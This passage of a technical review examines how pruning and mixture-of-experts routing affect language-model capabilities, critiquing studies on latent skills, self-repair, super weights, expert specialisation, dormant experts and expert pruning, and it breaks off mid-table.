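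Pruning can also damage skills that people find easy. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), removing a quarter of the layers cut average accuracy on simple arithmetic to 29%, and further training did not fully restore it. Losses also differ between languages. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used Wanda with English calibration text to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B. Its accuracy on open questions fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili. It is therefore only a rough rule that pruning harms hard tasks first, because the damage also depends on what was scarce in the training data or calibration text.

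### Lost skills and skills that are harder to produce

A model that scores lower after pruning may still have the skill being tested. Wen and colleagues took questions that the intact model could answer both freely and as multiple choice. After pruning, the model failed to produce the answer but still picked it from a list for 39% of these questions in Swahili and 12% in English. In these cases, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions, compared with 17th on questions that even the intact model had failed.

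The pruned model's top answer was right 37.8% of the time, down from 46.9% before pruning. With ten attempts, the share of questions with at least one right answer barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. Adding one worked example to the prompt shrank the Swahili gap between the intact and pruned models from 23.5 points to 5.5, though the example may have helped partly by showing the expected format. Smaller Qwen models lost more, often including the ability to pick the right answer from a list. All the questions came with a passage, so the results are better evidence about answering from a text than about recalling facts.

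Reasoning models can fail after pruning because they don't stop generating text. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and tested it on mathematics problems that the intact version had solved. When they removed 60% of the weights instead of 50%, the share of attempts that never finished rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. In 41.4% of the unfinished attempts at 60%, the model reached the correct answer, typically about an eighth of the way through, but then kept reasoning or fell into a loop. Quadrupling the length limit recovered almost none of the lost answers. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) reports that models specialised for mathematics and code also sometimes gave the right answer and then got stuck.

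To test whether pruning had removed the model's ability to stop reasoning, Nguyen and colleagues fed the pruned model solutions written by the intact one. With 60% of its weights removed, the model still assigned a probability above 0.92 to the end-of-reasoning marker in the right place. At 70%, the probability was about 0.04. The researchers also compared the model's internal state in continuations that stopped and continuations that didn't, and added the average difference back while the model ran. This improved accuracy without changing any weights, so part of the lost performance was recoverable from the remaining weights.

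These pruned models therefore have latent capabilities, but extra attempts do not recover all of the lost performance. Song and Zheng estimated how many competition problems a pruned model would solve at least once if pruning had reduced every problem's success rate by the same factor. On that assumption, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would have solved 92.1% of them after losing 40% of the width of its neuron layers, but it solved only 63.3%. Pruning had reduced the success rate far more on some problems than on others, though even thousands of failed attempts cannot prove that the model can no longer solve a problem.

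### Do rarely active features survive?

One recent result seems to conflict with the work on rare images and languages. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on three small language models before and after pruning, and counted a feature as surviving if it had a close match in the other autoencoder. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights of Gemma 3 1B, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, but only 14.6% of the most common fifth. Rarer features survived better in nearly all the conditions tested. Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features share many weights with one another, so pruning is more likely to disturb them.

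This effect might mean that pruning spares rarely used skills, but the matching method may have produced much of it. Two autoencoders trained on the same intact model from different random starting points shared fewer than 4% of their features, whereas autoencoders trained on the intact and lightly pruned models shared 50–80%. That difference suggests that the autoencoders for the intact and pruned models began from the same starting point. A feature that rarely fires gets few training updates, so it may stay close to where it began in both autoencoders and be counted as surviving, regardless of how pruning changed the model.

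How well a feature survived pruning also didn't track its importance. Borobia and colleagues switched off the features with the best and worst matches one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The effects differed by at most 1.2% between the two groups. A matching feature therefore isn't evidence that the skill it belongs to still works.

### Removing one skill on purpose

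Ordinary pruning tries to preserve everything, but the same tools can target a skill. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, scored each neuron by its importance on the material to remove, divided by its importance on the material to keep:

score = importance on forget set / importance on retain set

The researchers scored each neuron by dividing its importance on code by its importance on general text. A neuron with an importance of 6 on code and 2 on general text scores 3, so it is deleted before a neuron with 10 on both, which scores 1. Dividing protects neurons that are important on both. The researchers deleted the highest-scoring neurons in small batches and recomputed the scores after each batch.

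The method reduced performance on code much more than on general text, so some neurons specialise. But general performance also fell as pruning continued, as one would expect if many neurons contribute to several skills. The method also needs examples that activate the unwanted skill, so it can't target a skill that appears only after an unknown password.

### Components that take over when others fail

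A more basic problem for any study that deletes parts is that the remaining parts can change what they do. Consider a third toy network, with a main adder *m* and a backup *b*:

*m* = ReLU(*x* + *y*)

*b* = ReLU(*x* + *y* − *m*)

output = *m* + *b*

When the inputs are 23 and 34, the main adder outputs 57 and the backup outputs 0. Ablating the backup doesn't change the answer. Ablating the main adder sets *m* to 0, so the backup outputs 57 and the answer is still right. Someone who tests the neurons one at a time would conclude that neither matters, yet ablating both reduces the answer to 0. Because the backup outputs 0 on every sum while the main adder is intact, Wanda would give its outgoing weight a score of zero.

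In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to". They traced the answer, "Anna", to a circuit of 26 attention heads, components that move information between tokens. Some of these heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When they switched off the name movers, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying.

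Larger models also compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that when one attention layer was switched off, a later one often partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and might therefore teach redundancy. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar compensation across several model families when single attention heads were ablated on ordinary text. The repair was usually partial, varied a lot between prompts and sometimes overshot. Some of it came from a step near the end of the network that rescales all its activations, so self-repair doesn't always mean that the model holds a second copy of the skill.

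Deleting one part can also make an intact part harmful. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 and examined the same circuit. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of the neurons, all 26 of the circuit's heads remained, but the name movers pushed towards the wrong name. The model chose correctly only 17.7% of the time, far worse than guessing between the two names. Yet it predicted general text better than a version that had lost random heads. An investigator who checked only general text prediction, or only whether the circuit's heads remained, would have missed the damage.

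### One weight that breaks a model

Most small weights are individually dispensable, but a few weights are essential. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* reports that removing one particular weight from Llama-7B left it unable to produce meaningful text. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose about a thousandfold, and its accuracy on standard tests fell to the level of guessing. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than this one, did little harm.

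This "super weight" sits in an early layer and produces one enormous activation, which later layers carry forward regardless of the prompt. Without that activation, the model overproduces common words such as "the" at the expense of meaningful ones. Apple's method finds super weights by looking for the spikes in activation that they cause. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that deleting the weights on Apple's published list badly damaged all five models tested. In five other models, deleting the largest weights in the same type of matrix had no measurable effect, so size alone doesn't identify a super weight.

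A loss after pruning is evidence that the model depends on the deleted weights, but not that those weights store the lost skill. Llama-7B depends on a single "super weight" for almost everything it does, yet nobody would conclude that this weight stores the model's knowledge of geography. The case for storage is stronger if the loss is mostly confined to one skill, is larger than the loss from deleting the same number of random weights, and persists when the model gets more attempts or a different question format. Many of the failures that Wen and colleagues found would not meet the last condition.

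When a network keeps a skill after pruning, the deleted part may have been useless for that skill, or another part may have done the same job all along or taken over afterwards. Deleting suspected parts together can distinguish these cases, but there are too many combinations to try them all. A single layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs.

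## How routers choose experts, and whether useful experts stay idle

Unlike pruning, which permanently removes parts of a network, a mixture of experts (MoE) keeps all its parts but skips most of them for each token, with a router making a new selection every time. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, describe this design as standard in leading language models. An MoE seems an obvious place for a hidden skill, because if the router never sends a question to the expert that could answer it, the model fails even though the answer is in its weights.

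### One layer, step by step

An MoE layer receives a list of numbers *x*, the hidden state, which represents the current token in its context. In the common version that Nakamura and colleagues use, the layer then works in four steps:

1. The router multiplies *x* by its own learned weights *W*, which gives every expert a score: *s* = *xW*.
2. The router picks the *k* experts with the highest scores.
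3. It turns those *k* scores into shares that add up to 1. Expert *i* gets the share *g*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ), where the sum runs over the picked experts only. Every other expert gets zero.
4. The picked experts process *x*, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to their shares: *y* = Σᵢ *g*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*x*).

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines six models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and picks 8 of them per token. If the eight highest scores in one layer are 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, their exponentials add up to about 45. The top expert gets a share of 20.1/45, or 0.45, the next two get 0.16 each, the next three 0.06 each, and the last two 0.02 each. An expert with a score of −0.1 comes ninth and does nothing, although its score is almost the same as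 the eighth expert's. An idle expert may therefore have only narrowly missed selection. Because there are about 1.4 trillion ways to pick 8 experts out of 128, a test can use every expert in a layer and still cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

Nothing in these steps makes the router spread its picks. Without a correction, training tends to settle on a few experts and leave the others undertrained, as Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, explain. Developers therefore often add a load-balancing term to the quantity that training minimises:

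*L* = *L*_CE + α*L*_LB + β*L*_RZ

*L*_CE measures how badly the model predicts the next token, *L*_LB grows when the router uses experts unevenly, and *L*_RZ keeps the router's scores from becoming too large. Nakamura and colleagues set α to 0.01 and β to 0.001, so training only mildly pushes the router to use experts evenly.

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) gives a simplified version of *L*_LB. This version takes each expert's average probability over a batch of tokens, subtracts the equal share, squares the difference and adds up the squares. If a layer has two experts with average probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the term is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. It is zero when both averages are 0.5.

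This pressure also affects which information the router uses. Wang and colleagues write each token's hidden state as μ + ξ, where μ is common to all tokens and ξ is specific to each token. If μ raised some experts' scores more than others, it would favour the same experts on every token. They prove that, in a simplified setting, a router that nearly minimises the balancing term must give μ the same effect on every expert's score. Adding the same constant to all the scores doesn't change their ranking or the shares, so the router in effect ignores what the tokens have in common.

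### Idle on most tokens, busy in every test

With an even load, each of Qwen3's experts handles 8/128, or 6.25%, of the tokens. It is idle for almost 94% of them but still runs often, unlike the neuron in Network A, which never fired on the ordinary test. If tokens were independent, an expert would have only a 0.16% chance of staying idle for 100 tokens in a row. A test of 1,000 questions with 100 tokens each would use it about 6,250 times. Even an expert with a hundredth of the even load would run about 60 times.

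Routers use experts unevenly in practice, in some models by design. *SmallThinker* (2025) describes two models, with 32 and 64 experts per layer, that run on laptops and phones. The developers wanted each task to rely on a few experts, which a device could keep in fast memory while leaving the rest in slower storage. They relaxed the load-balancing loss so that the router could favour different experts for different groups of training text. They measured how often each expert ran on school mathematics, programming problems, and English and Chinese Wikipedia. In all four datasets, 70–80% of experts ran on fewer than 14% of tokens, and the rest ran on roughly 40–60%.

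The less-used experts still run fairly often. The smaller model picks 4 of its 32 experts for each token, so the average expert runs on 12.5% of tokens. If a fifth of the experts each ran on 40% of tokens, the rest would average 5.6%, or about 5,600 uses in a test of 100,000 tokens. A few experts could still be almost unused despite that average, and 14% is only an upper limit. But a model with a stricter balancing loss should have a more even load.

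Mixtral 8x7B, an older and coarser model, picks 2 of 8 experts in each of its 32 layers. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, recorded its picks on ten harmless and ten harmful prompts. If the model used its 256 experts evenly, 205 of them would account for 80% of the picks. Instead, an average of 151 experts accounted for that share on harmless prompts and 154 on harmful ones. The busiest expert in each layer received about 24% of that layer's picks on average, roughly twice an even share.

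Siddiky classed 216 of the 256 experts as shared between the two kinds of prompt, 22 as mainly used for harmless prompts and 18 as mainly used for harmful ones. This gives no sign of a set of experts that only harmful prompts activate, but the result is rough. It comes from 20 prompts, and an expert counted as "shared" if its portion of its layer's picks differed by less than 5 percentage points between the groups. An even portion is 12.5%, so a "shared" expert could still be used much more for one kind of prompt.

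Usage counts taken only on prompts can also make essential experts look unused, because a model may use different experts to read a prompt than to write an answer. Wang and colleagues found that the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, used nearly identical experts to read an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The researchers then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing the ones the model used most on a single handwritten paragraph. The model's loss rose by less than 10% on prompts but substantially on answers, so some experts that were idle during reading were important during writing. The researchers did not find a comparable effect in ERNIE-4.5, a model that does not reason before answering.

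It can also be a mistake to assume that a busy expert contributes a lot. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) points out that when a router picks an expert, it only gives that expert the opportunity to process a token. The expert may then output something close to zero.

### Specialisation by subject or by token

Researchers disagree about what makes a router pick one expert over another, and the answer affects whether a test could miss hidden skills. If experts specialise by subject, a test without chemistry questions could leave a chemistry expert mostly idle. If they specialise by type of token, the ordinary words and punctuation in any test will activate nearly all of them.

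Herbst and colleagues trace the subject view to reports on models such as OLMoE and DeepSeek, and the token view to reports on Mixtral and OpenMoE. According to Siddiky, the original Mixtral report found that routing followed syntax more than subject, with a mild exception for mathematics. More recent evidence for the subject view comes from *What Gets Activated* (2026), which identifies "domain experts" in three models and changes the router's output to raise or lower their shares. Accuracy on mathematics questions was 1.2 to 5.5 points higher when those shares were raised than when they were lowered. Those experts therefore matter for mathematics, though they may also matter for other things.

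Wang and colleagues give a simpler account of routing. The router only multiplies the hidden state by fixed weights *W*, so the scores for two hidden states *h*₁ and *h*₂ differ by (*h*₁ − *h*₂)*W*, which is small when the states are close. Very different hidden states can still lead to the same experts, though. On this account, experts specialise in whatever the hidden state encodes at that depth. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the router sent the word "apple" to largely the same experts in everyday text and in code. The overlap shrank in later layers, which is hard to explain if only the token matters.

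They also found that subject matter predicts routing poorly at a finer scale. They ran 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems through three MoE models. Solutions to the same problem by two different models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model did. The way a solution was written evidently affected routing about as much as the problem did. Because all the problems were mathematical, this comparison cannot show whether mathematics and medicine use different experts. When the researchers compared mathematical text with general web text, both hidden states and expert use differed more between the two collections than within them.

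Two other groups reject the idea that experts must specialize in either subjects or tokens. Herbst and colleagues used a language model to label hundreds of experts, based on texts where each expert was highly active. They conclude that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Lasy and colleagues argue that one expert handles several unrelated topics. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select each expert, and sorted features into about 50 clusters by meaning. If each expert had one subject, its features should fall into a single cluster. In gpt-oss-20b they fell into 11.3 clusters on average, compared with about 16.6 for random assignment, so each expert's topics were only somewhat related.

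The single-cluster prediction is demanding, because a broad subject such as medicine could easily occupy several of 50 clusters. But Lasy and colleagues offer two plausible reasons why experts might mix topics. Unrelated topics seldom occur together, so they interfere less when they share an expert. Load balancing may also cause mixing, because a small training batch covers few subjects and the balancing loss spreads its tokens across all the experts, which splits each subject up. The two groups' findings may be compatible, since the router could pick an expert for many reasons while the expert has its strongest effect in only one of those cases.

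### Specialised neurons in mixed experts

Zhou and colleagues looked for specialisation among the neurons inside experts. Their score, Routing-Aware Magnitude Profiling (RAMP), measures how much a neuron adds to a layer's output over a sample of text. For neuron *i* in expert *e*, it is

*I* = √(Σₜ [*p*(*t*) *a*(*t*)]²) · ‖*w*‖

where *p*(*t*) is the expert's share on token *t*, *a*(*t*) is the neuron's activation, and ‖*w*‖ is the overall size of the neuron's outgoing weights. Suppose the router picks the expert on two tokens. On one its share is 0.5 and the activation is 6, which gives 3, and on the other the share is 0.4 and the activation is 10, which gives 4. If ‖*w*‖ is 2, the score is √(9 + 16) × 2 = 10. Tokens that go to other experts add nothing.

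The researchers collected nine groups of text covering chat, code, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, with 128 documents in each, and split every group in half. In each layer they selected the 6.25% of neurons with the highest scores, a figure that matches Qwen3's even load only by coincidence. Across the six models, the two halves of one group shared 58–74% of their selected neurons on average, while different groups shared 15–24%. Random selection would give about 6%.

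Two checks suggest that routing alone does not produce this pattern, even though a neuron's score partly reflects how often the router picks its expert. When Zhou and colleagues divided the scores by the number of tokens each expert received, the gap between same-group and different-group overlap shrank but remained at 27–40 points. Within each expert, the neurons selected for the two halves of a group also overlapped by 22–40 points more than the number of selected neurons would predict. Different subjects therefore rely on different neurons, even within experts they share.

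These neurons are concentrated in certain experts, but the router also uses those experts for other subjects. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 38% of the neurons selected for a group were selected for that group only. On average, 16% of the experts in a layer held a disproportionate number of these exclusive neurons, together containing 83% of them. Those experts received 40% of the router's picks on text from their own group and 14% on text from other groups, close to the 16% they would receive if all experts were picked equally often. In Qwen1.5-MoE, an older model, the two shares were much closer, at 27% and 23%.

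This fits both sides of the dispute. Routers favour particular experts for particular subjects, as the subject view holds, but each expert serves several subjects, so its list of tokens can look mixed. Zhou and colleagues measured the role of the tokens themselves by repeating the comparison with only the 6 to 11 types of token that occurred in every group of text. Overlap between different groups rose (from 16% to 29% in Qwen3), so common tokens explain some of the sharing. But 74–91% of the gap between same-group and different-group overlap remained, and the model used different neurons for the same token in a medical text and in code.

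An expert's usage count is therefore weak evidence that a test has exercised what the expert contains. A history test could run an expert thousands of times without strongly activating its chemistry neurons. The test's format also affects which neurons are selected. Multiple-choice and free-text material on the same subject shared only 35% of their selected neurons on average, while two samples in the same format shared more than 60%. A multiple-choice medical test may therefore fail to activate many of the neurons the model uses when it writes medical advice.

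Zhou and colleagues also tested whether models need the neurons that RAMP ranks highest. Deleting the top 10% for code reduced scores on two programming tests to 0.4% or less in all six models, whereas deleting a random 10% never lowered the score on any of their tests by more than about 16 points. However, they tested each damaged model only on the subject whose neurons they had deleted. Many high-scoring neurons serve several subjects, so deleting those for code may have severely damaged performance in mathematics too. The experiment shows that these neurons are important for code, but the evidence that they are specific to code comes from the overlaps.

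RAMP can also reveal neurons that contribute nothing. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B each had 59,093 neurons, out of about 5.2 million, that scored exactly zero on both halves of the text. Some may belong to experts that the router never picked, but at least some were in experts that did run, because each expert has 512 neurons and 59,093 is not a multiple of 512. The identical count in two successive models suggests that these neurons died during training and that other inputs would not activate them.

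### The search for dormant experts

A dormant expert holds something useful for an input, but the router does not pick it for that input. In *Awakening Dormant Experts*, Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) argue that such experts cause some of the false statements MoE models make. They say routers learn to favour common patterns, so experts with knowledge of rare facts get low scores when a question needs them. If they are right, the model fails to reach this knowledge, but nothing is blocking it.

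Their method, Counterfactual Routing, prepares a set of scores in advance and then uses them to change the router's picks. The preparation has four steps:

1. Run the model on 1,000 tokens of web text and measure how badly it predicts each one. Treat the worst 10% as "hard" tokens that need knowledge and the best 10% as "easy" ones that need only syntax.
2. Increase the output of one layer by 10% and measure how much the predictions get worse. Divide the damage on hard tokens by the damage on easy ones. A layer with a high ratio, *R*, counts as rich in knowledge.
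3. For each expert, take the hard tokens on which the router picked it. Set its share to zero, divide that share among the other experts in proportion to their own, and measure how much the loss increases. The researchers call this virtual ablation, because it leaves the weights unchanged.
4. Average the increase over those tokens. The result is the expert's Counterfactual Expert Impact (CEI):

CEI = average of (loss without the expert − loss with it)

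Suppose an expert ran on three hard tokens, and removing it raised the loss by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. Its CEI would be 0.3. A negative score would mean the model predicted those tokens better without the expert.

When the model answers questions, the method keeps the total number of active experts about the same but moves them between layers. Qwen3 normally uses 48 × 8 = 384 experts per token. A layer whose *R* is 1.5 times the average gets 12 of them, and one with half the average gets 4. Within a layer, the method picks the experts with the highest values of

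router probability + 0.1 × CEI

after rescaling the CEI scores in each layer to run from 0 to 1. For example, an expert with a router probability of 0.03 and a rescaled CEI of 0.2 scores 0.05. Another with a probability of only 0.01 but a CEI of 0.9 scores 0.10, so it overtakes the first.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on three models, using TruthfulQA, FACTOR and TriviaQA. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and they scored it in three ways. FACTOR tests whether a model ranks a true continuation of a text above false ones, and TriviaQA contains direct factual questions. The researchers also checked for side effects on other tests, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the change from standard routing in percentage points.

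| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, single best answer | +1.0 | +1.7 | +2.3 |
| TruthfulQA, probability on true answers | +1.5 | +11.7 | +1.6 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | +3.4 | +16.8 | +2.4 |
| FACTOR, news | +2.5 | +1.8 | +1.1 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | +2.0 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| TriviaQA | +1.2 | −0.4 | +3.7 |
| Average of the six scores above | +1.9 | +5.4 | +1.9 |
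| GSM8K (side effects) | +0.8 | −2.5 | −1.6 |

Other results support the idea that the choice of experts matters. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 did better with this method than with standard routing and 12 experts per layer, so adding the router's next choices was less effective than changing the order. Changing only the picks within layers added 1.3 points to Qwen3's score, compared with 0.4 points for only moving experts between layers. In the 105-billion-parameter TeleChat3, the method raised three TruthfulQA scores and one TriviaQA score by 0.9 to 1.7 points.

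### Where the gains come from

Hu and colleagues report an average gain of 3.1 points, but most of it comes from DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The other two models gained 1.9 points each. Two of the 18 scores, both for DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, account for about half of the total improvement, and the other 16 rose by 1.7 points on average. The researchers also chose the strength of the CEI bonus, 0.1, using a separate portion of TruthfulQA, which gave the method some advantage on that test.

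TruthfulQA is also an odd test for a theory about rare knowledge. One of the paper's examples is whether people use only 10% of their brains. The correct answer is widely available, and the question is hard because the myth is more common. On TriviaQA, which fits the theory better, one model gained 3.7 points, another gained 1.2 and DeepSeek lost 0.4. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS also scored lower in mathematics, so changing the router's picks does some harm, although average performance on the general tests moved by less than half a point in every model.

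The CEI scores are based on only 100 tokens, the hardest 10% of 1,000. In a Qwen3 layer, those tokens produce 800 picks for 128 experts, or about six per expert if the load is even. An expert with a tenth of that load would have roughly a 50% chance of never being picked, and would then have no score. Hard tokens also don't necessarily involve rare facts, since a model may predict a token badly because of a typing error or because many different words would fit.

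The bonus of up to 0.1 is also large compared with the average router probability, which is 1/128, or about 0.008, when there are 128 experts. It can easily override the router's ranking unless the router strongly favours particular experts. Each expert gets the same bonus on every token, whether the question concerns law or medicine, so the bonus is not tailored to the question. It generally favours experts that were important on other difficult text, and some of the gain might come from using strong general-purpose experts more often.

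A control with random picks does not settle this. With random routing, Qwen3's average on the factual tests fell by 4.0 points, and it still scored 75% on GSM8K. That damage is surprisingly mild. When Zhou and colleagues deleted a random quarter of the neurons in the same model's experts, its score on a harder mathematics test fell to almost zero. The random control may have replaced only some of the picked experts. Even if it replaced them all, it does not compare the CEI bonus with an equally large bonus for, say, the busiest experts.

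The most important limit on calling experts "dormant" is that an expert gets a CEI score only from tokens on which the router already picked it. Hu and colleagues treat experts with high CEI and low router probability as knowledgeable experts that the router neglects. Their plot shows that these experts helped on some tokens and had low probabilities overall, but not that they would have helped on the tokens where the router passed them over. The improved scores are indirect evidence that some would have. The study therefore supports the claim that routers underuse some experts on some inputs, but it identifies none that routers never use.

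A more direct test would be to take a question the model gets wrong, force in one unpicked expert at a time, and check whether the correct answer becomes more likely. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, that would take 48 × 120 = 5,760 trials for a single token. Some would raise the correct answer's probability by chance, so a convincing result would need the same expert to help on new questions about the same fact.

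## What is lost when experts are removed

Researchers can force an idle expert to run to see whether it would have helped, or delete an expert to see whether the model needs it. Developers have run many deletion experiments, mostly to save the memory that idle experts take up. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Experts are Equal*, calculate that experts make up about 96% of the weights of Mixtral 8x7B.

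### How expert pruning works

Expert pruning usually has three steps and needs no retraining:

1. Run the model on a calibration set and record what the router and the experts do in each layer.
2. Score the experts and delete the ones with the lowest scores.
3. Let the router choose among the remaining experts, and rescale (renormalise) their shares so that they still add up to 1.

Suppose a router picks two experts per token and gives experts A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. It picks A and B, with shares of 0.5/0.8 = 0.63 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.37. If we delete B, C takes its place, and the shares become 0.77 for A and 0.23 for C. The layer works as before on any token for which the router would not have picked B, so a test can reveal the loss of B only if some of its tokens would have used B.

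### Two ways to score experts

Lu and colleagues look for the group of experts that best reproduces the layer's original output. For each layer, they choose the set *C* of *r* experts that minimises

‖*F*′(*x*, *C*) − *F*(*x*)‖

where *F*(*x*) is the output of the full layer on the calibration tokens, *F*′(*x*, *C*) is the output with only the experts in *C*, and the bars stand for the square root of the summed squared differences. In Mixtral, there are only 28 ways to keep 6 of a layer's 8 experts, and one can try them all. With 128 experts, there are about 2.4 × 10³⁷ ways to keep half.

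Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, instead score each expert separately. The REAP score of expert *i* is

*S*ᵢ = average of *g*ᵢ(*x*) · ‖*E*ᵢ(*x*)‖

where *g*ᵢ(*x*) is the expert's share, ‖*E*ᵢ(*x*)‖ is the size of its output, and the average runs only over tokens for which the router picked it. Suppose one expert runs on 1,000 tokens and contributes 1 each time, while another runs on 10 tokens and contributes 5 each time. Ranking by use, or by total contribution (1,000 against 50), would delete the second expert. REAP gives it a score of 5 against 1 and keeps it. Lasby and colleagues chose this average to protect specialists that the router rarely picks. The protection has a limit, though: if the router never picks an expert on the calibration text, there is nothing to average.

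A large output isn't always a useful one, and two experts can do the same job. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OMP-MoE*, return to reconstruction but build the set one expert at a time. At each step they add the expert with the largest gain,

Δ = 2⟨*R*, *V*⟩ − ‖*V*‖²

where *R* is the part of the layer's output still missing, *V* is the expert's contribution, and ⟨*R*, *V*⟩ is large when the two point the same way. If *R* is (4, 0), an expert that contributes (3, 0) has a gain of 24 − 9 = 15. One that contributes (3, 3) is larger but has a gain of only 24 − 18 = 6. After the first is in the set, *R* shrinks to (1, 0), and an exact duplicate would have a gain of 6 − 9 = −3. REAP would give the duplicates equal scores and might keep both.

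### Deleting the least-used experts

The simplest score is how often the router picks an expert, and it works badly. When Lu and colleagues deleted 2 of the 8 experts in each Mixtral layer, the average on eight general tests fell from 67.6% to 64.2% with their method, 63.0% with random deletion, and 60.8% when they deleted the least-used experts.

Removing the least-used experts can do far more damage in larger models. Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B, a programming model with 160 experts per layer, using calibration text that included code. The intact model averaged 63.6% on two programming tests. It averaged 61.9% after REAP and 1.0% after its least-used experts were removed. In the same comparison, the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 55.8% intact, 54.1% after REAP and 45.2% after its least-used experts were removed.

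So low use on a sample of text is poor evidence that a model can do without an expert. Deleting the little-used experts in Qwen3-Coder seems to have broken something much more general than programming skill. The model's score for calling software tools also fell, from 69.0% to 19.7%, and its multiple-choice average dropped from 75.0% to 50.6%. The result therefore doesn't mean that those experts store the model's programming skill.

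### How many experts a model can lose

Better methods of scoring experts make many of them look dispensable. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) pruned gpt-oss-20b using Lu and colleagues' method with a shortcut for the search. They tested the pruned models on mathematics problems and on multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects. The pruned model did best when it kept about three-quarters of its experts, sometimes scoring slightly higher than the intact model. With about half, it still roughly matched the intact model, and below that its scores fell more steeply.

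The choice of calibration text seemed to matter little, and using more than a small number of samples brought no consistent improvement. English text also worked well for tests in seven languages until the researchers removed a large share of the experts. All the subjects followed a similar curve, which Salim and colleagues take as a hint that redundancy is built into the architecture. They suggest load balancing as a cause, since it can leave experts with overlapping skills.

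They also caution that general calibration text favours general experts over specialists, so it may have produced the similar curves. Narrower calibration text or a wider range of tests might show that different subjects need different experts. Another reason for caution is that some scores rose after pruning. With web text for calibration, accuracy on MMLU went from 56.3% to 61.7%. A model that improves when it loses experts was probably not showing its full ability before, so the test is a rather imprecise measure of what it lost.

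Li and colleagues got a less favourable result from the same model. Removing a quarter of the experts lowered MMLU accuracy only from 56.6% to 55.5%, but removing half lowered it to 43.8% with their own method and 36.7% with Lu and colleagues' method. They used Wikipedia text for calibration and, for Lu and colleagues' method, tried only 200 of about 600 million possible combinations per layer, which may explain some of the difference. I trust the finding for a quarter of the experts much more than the one for half.

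### How the calibration text decides what survives

Other studies found that the choice of calibration text greatly affects the results. Lu and colleagues kept 6 of Mixtral's 8 experts in each layer and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The intact model scored 58.6%. The pruned model scored 41.0% after calibration on web text and 51.3% after calibration on mathematics. The two calibration sets led to the same choice of experts in only 4 of 32 layers, compared with about one layer expected by chance.

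Li and colleagues found a bigger gap in Qwen3-30B-A3B after removing half its experts. When they used Wikipedia text to choose which experts to keep, the model kept 93.3% of its average on six general tests, but its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 89.1% to 53.1%. When they used mathematical text instead, it scored 89.8% on GSM8K, slightly above the intact model. When they used code, it scored 89.6% on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, compared with 93.3% when intact.

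Lasby and colleagues found the trade-off with both web text and code as calibration data. Web text gave slightly better multiple-choice scores than code, but programming performance collapsed, and several pruned models wrote nothing coherent. When calibrated on code, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept nearly all its programming skill after losing half its experts, but its multiple-choice average fell from 72.1% to 50.3%.

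### A skill lost despite being in the sample

A pruned model can lose a skill even when the calibration text includes it. Zhou and colleagues prune individual neurons inside the experts with RAMPr, which ranks neurons by their RAMP scores. One version ranks each neuron by the sum of its scores over several groups of text. They used it to remove half the expert neurons from Qwen3-30B-A3B, with five groups of free-form text, including code, and six groups of multiple-choice questions. The table compares the result with a version of the model that had half its experts removed by REAP. MBPP is another programming test, and GPQA tests science.

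| Test | Intact | Half the neurons removed (RAMPr) | Half the experts removed (REAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 79.5% | 73.3% | 50.2% |
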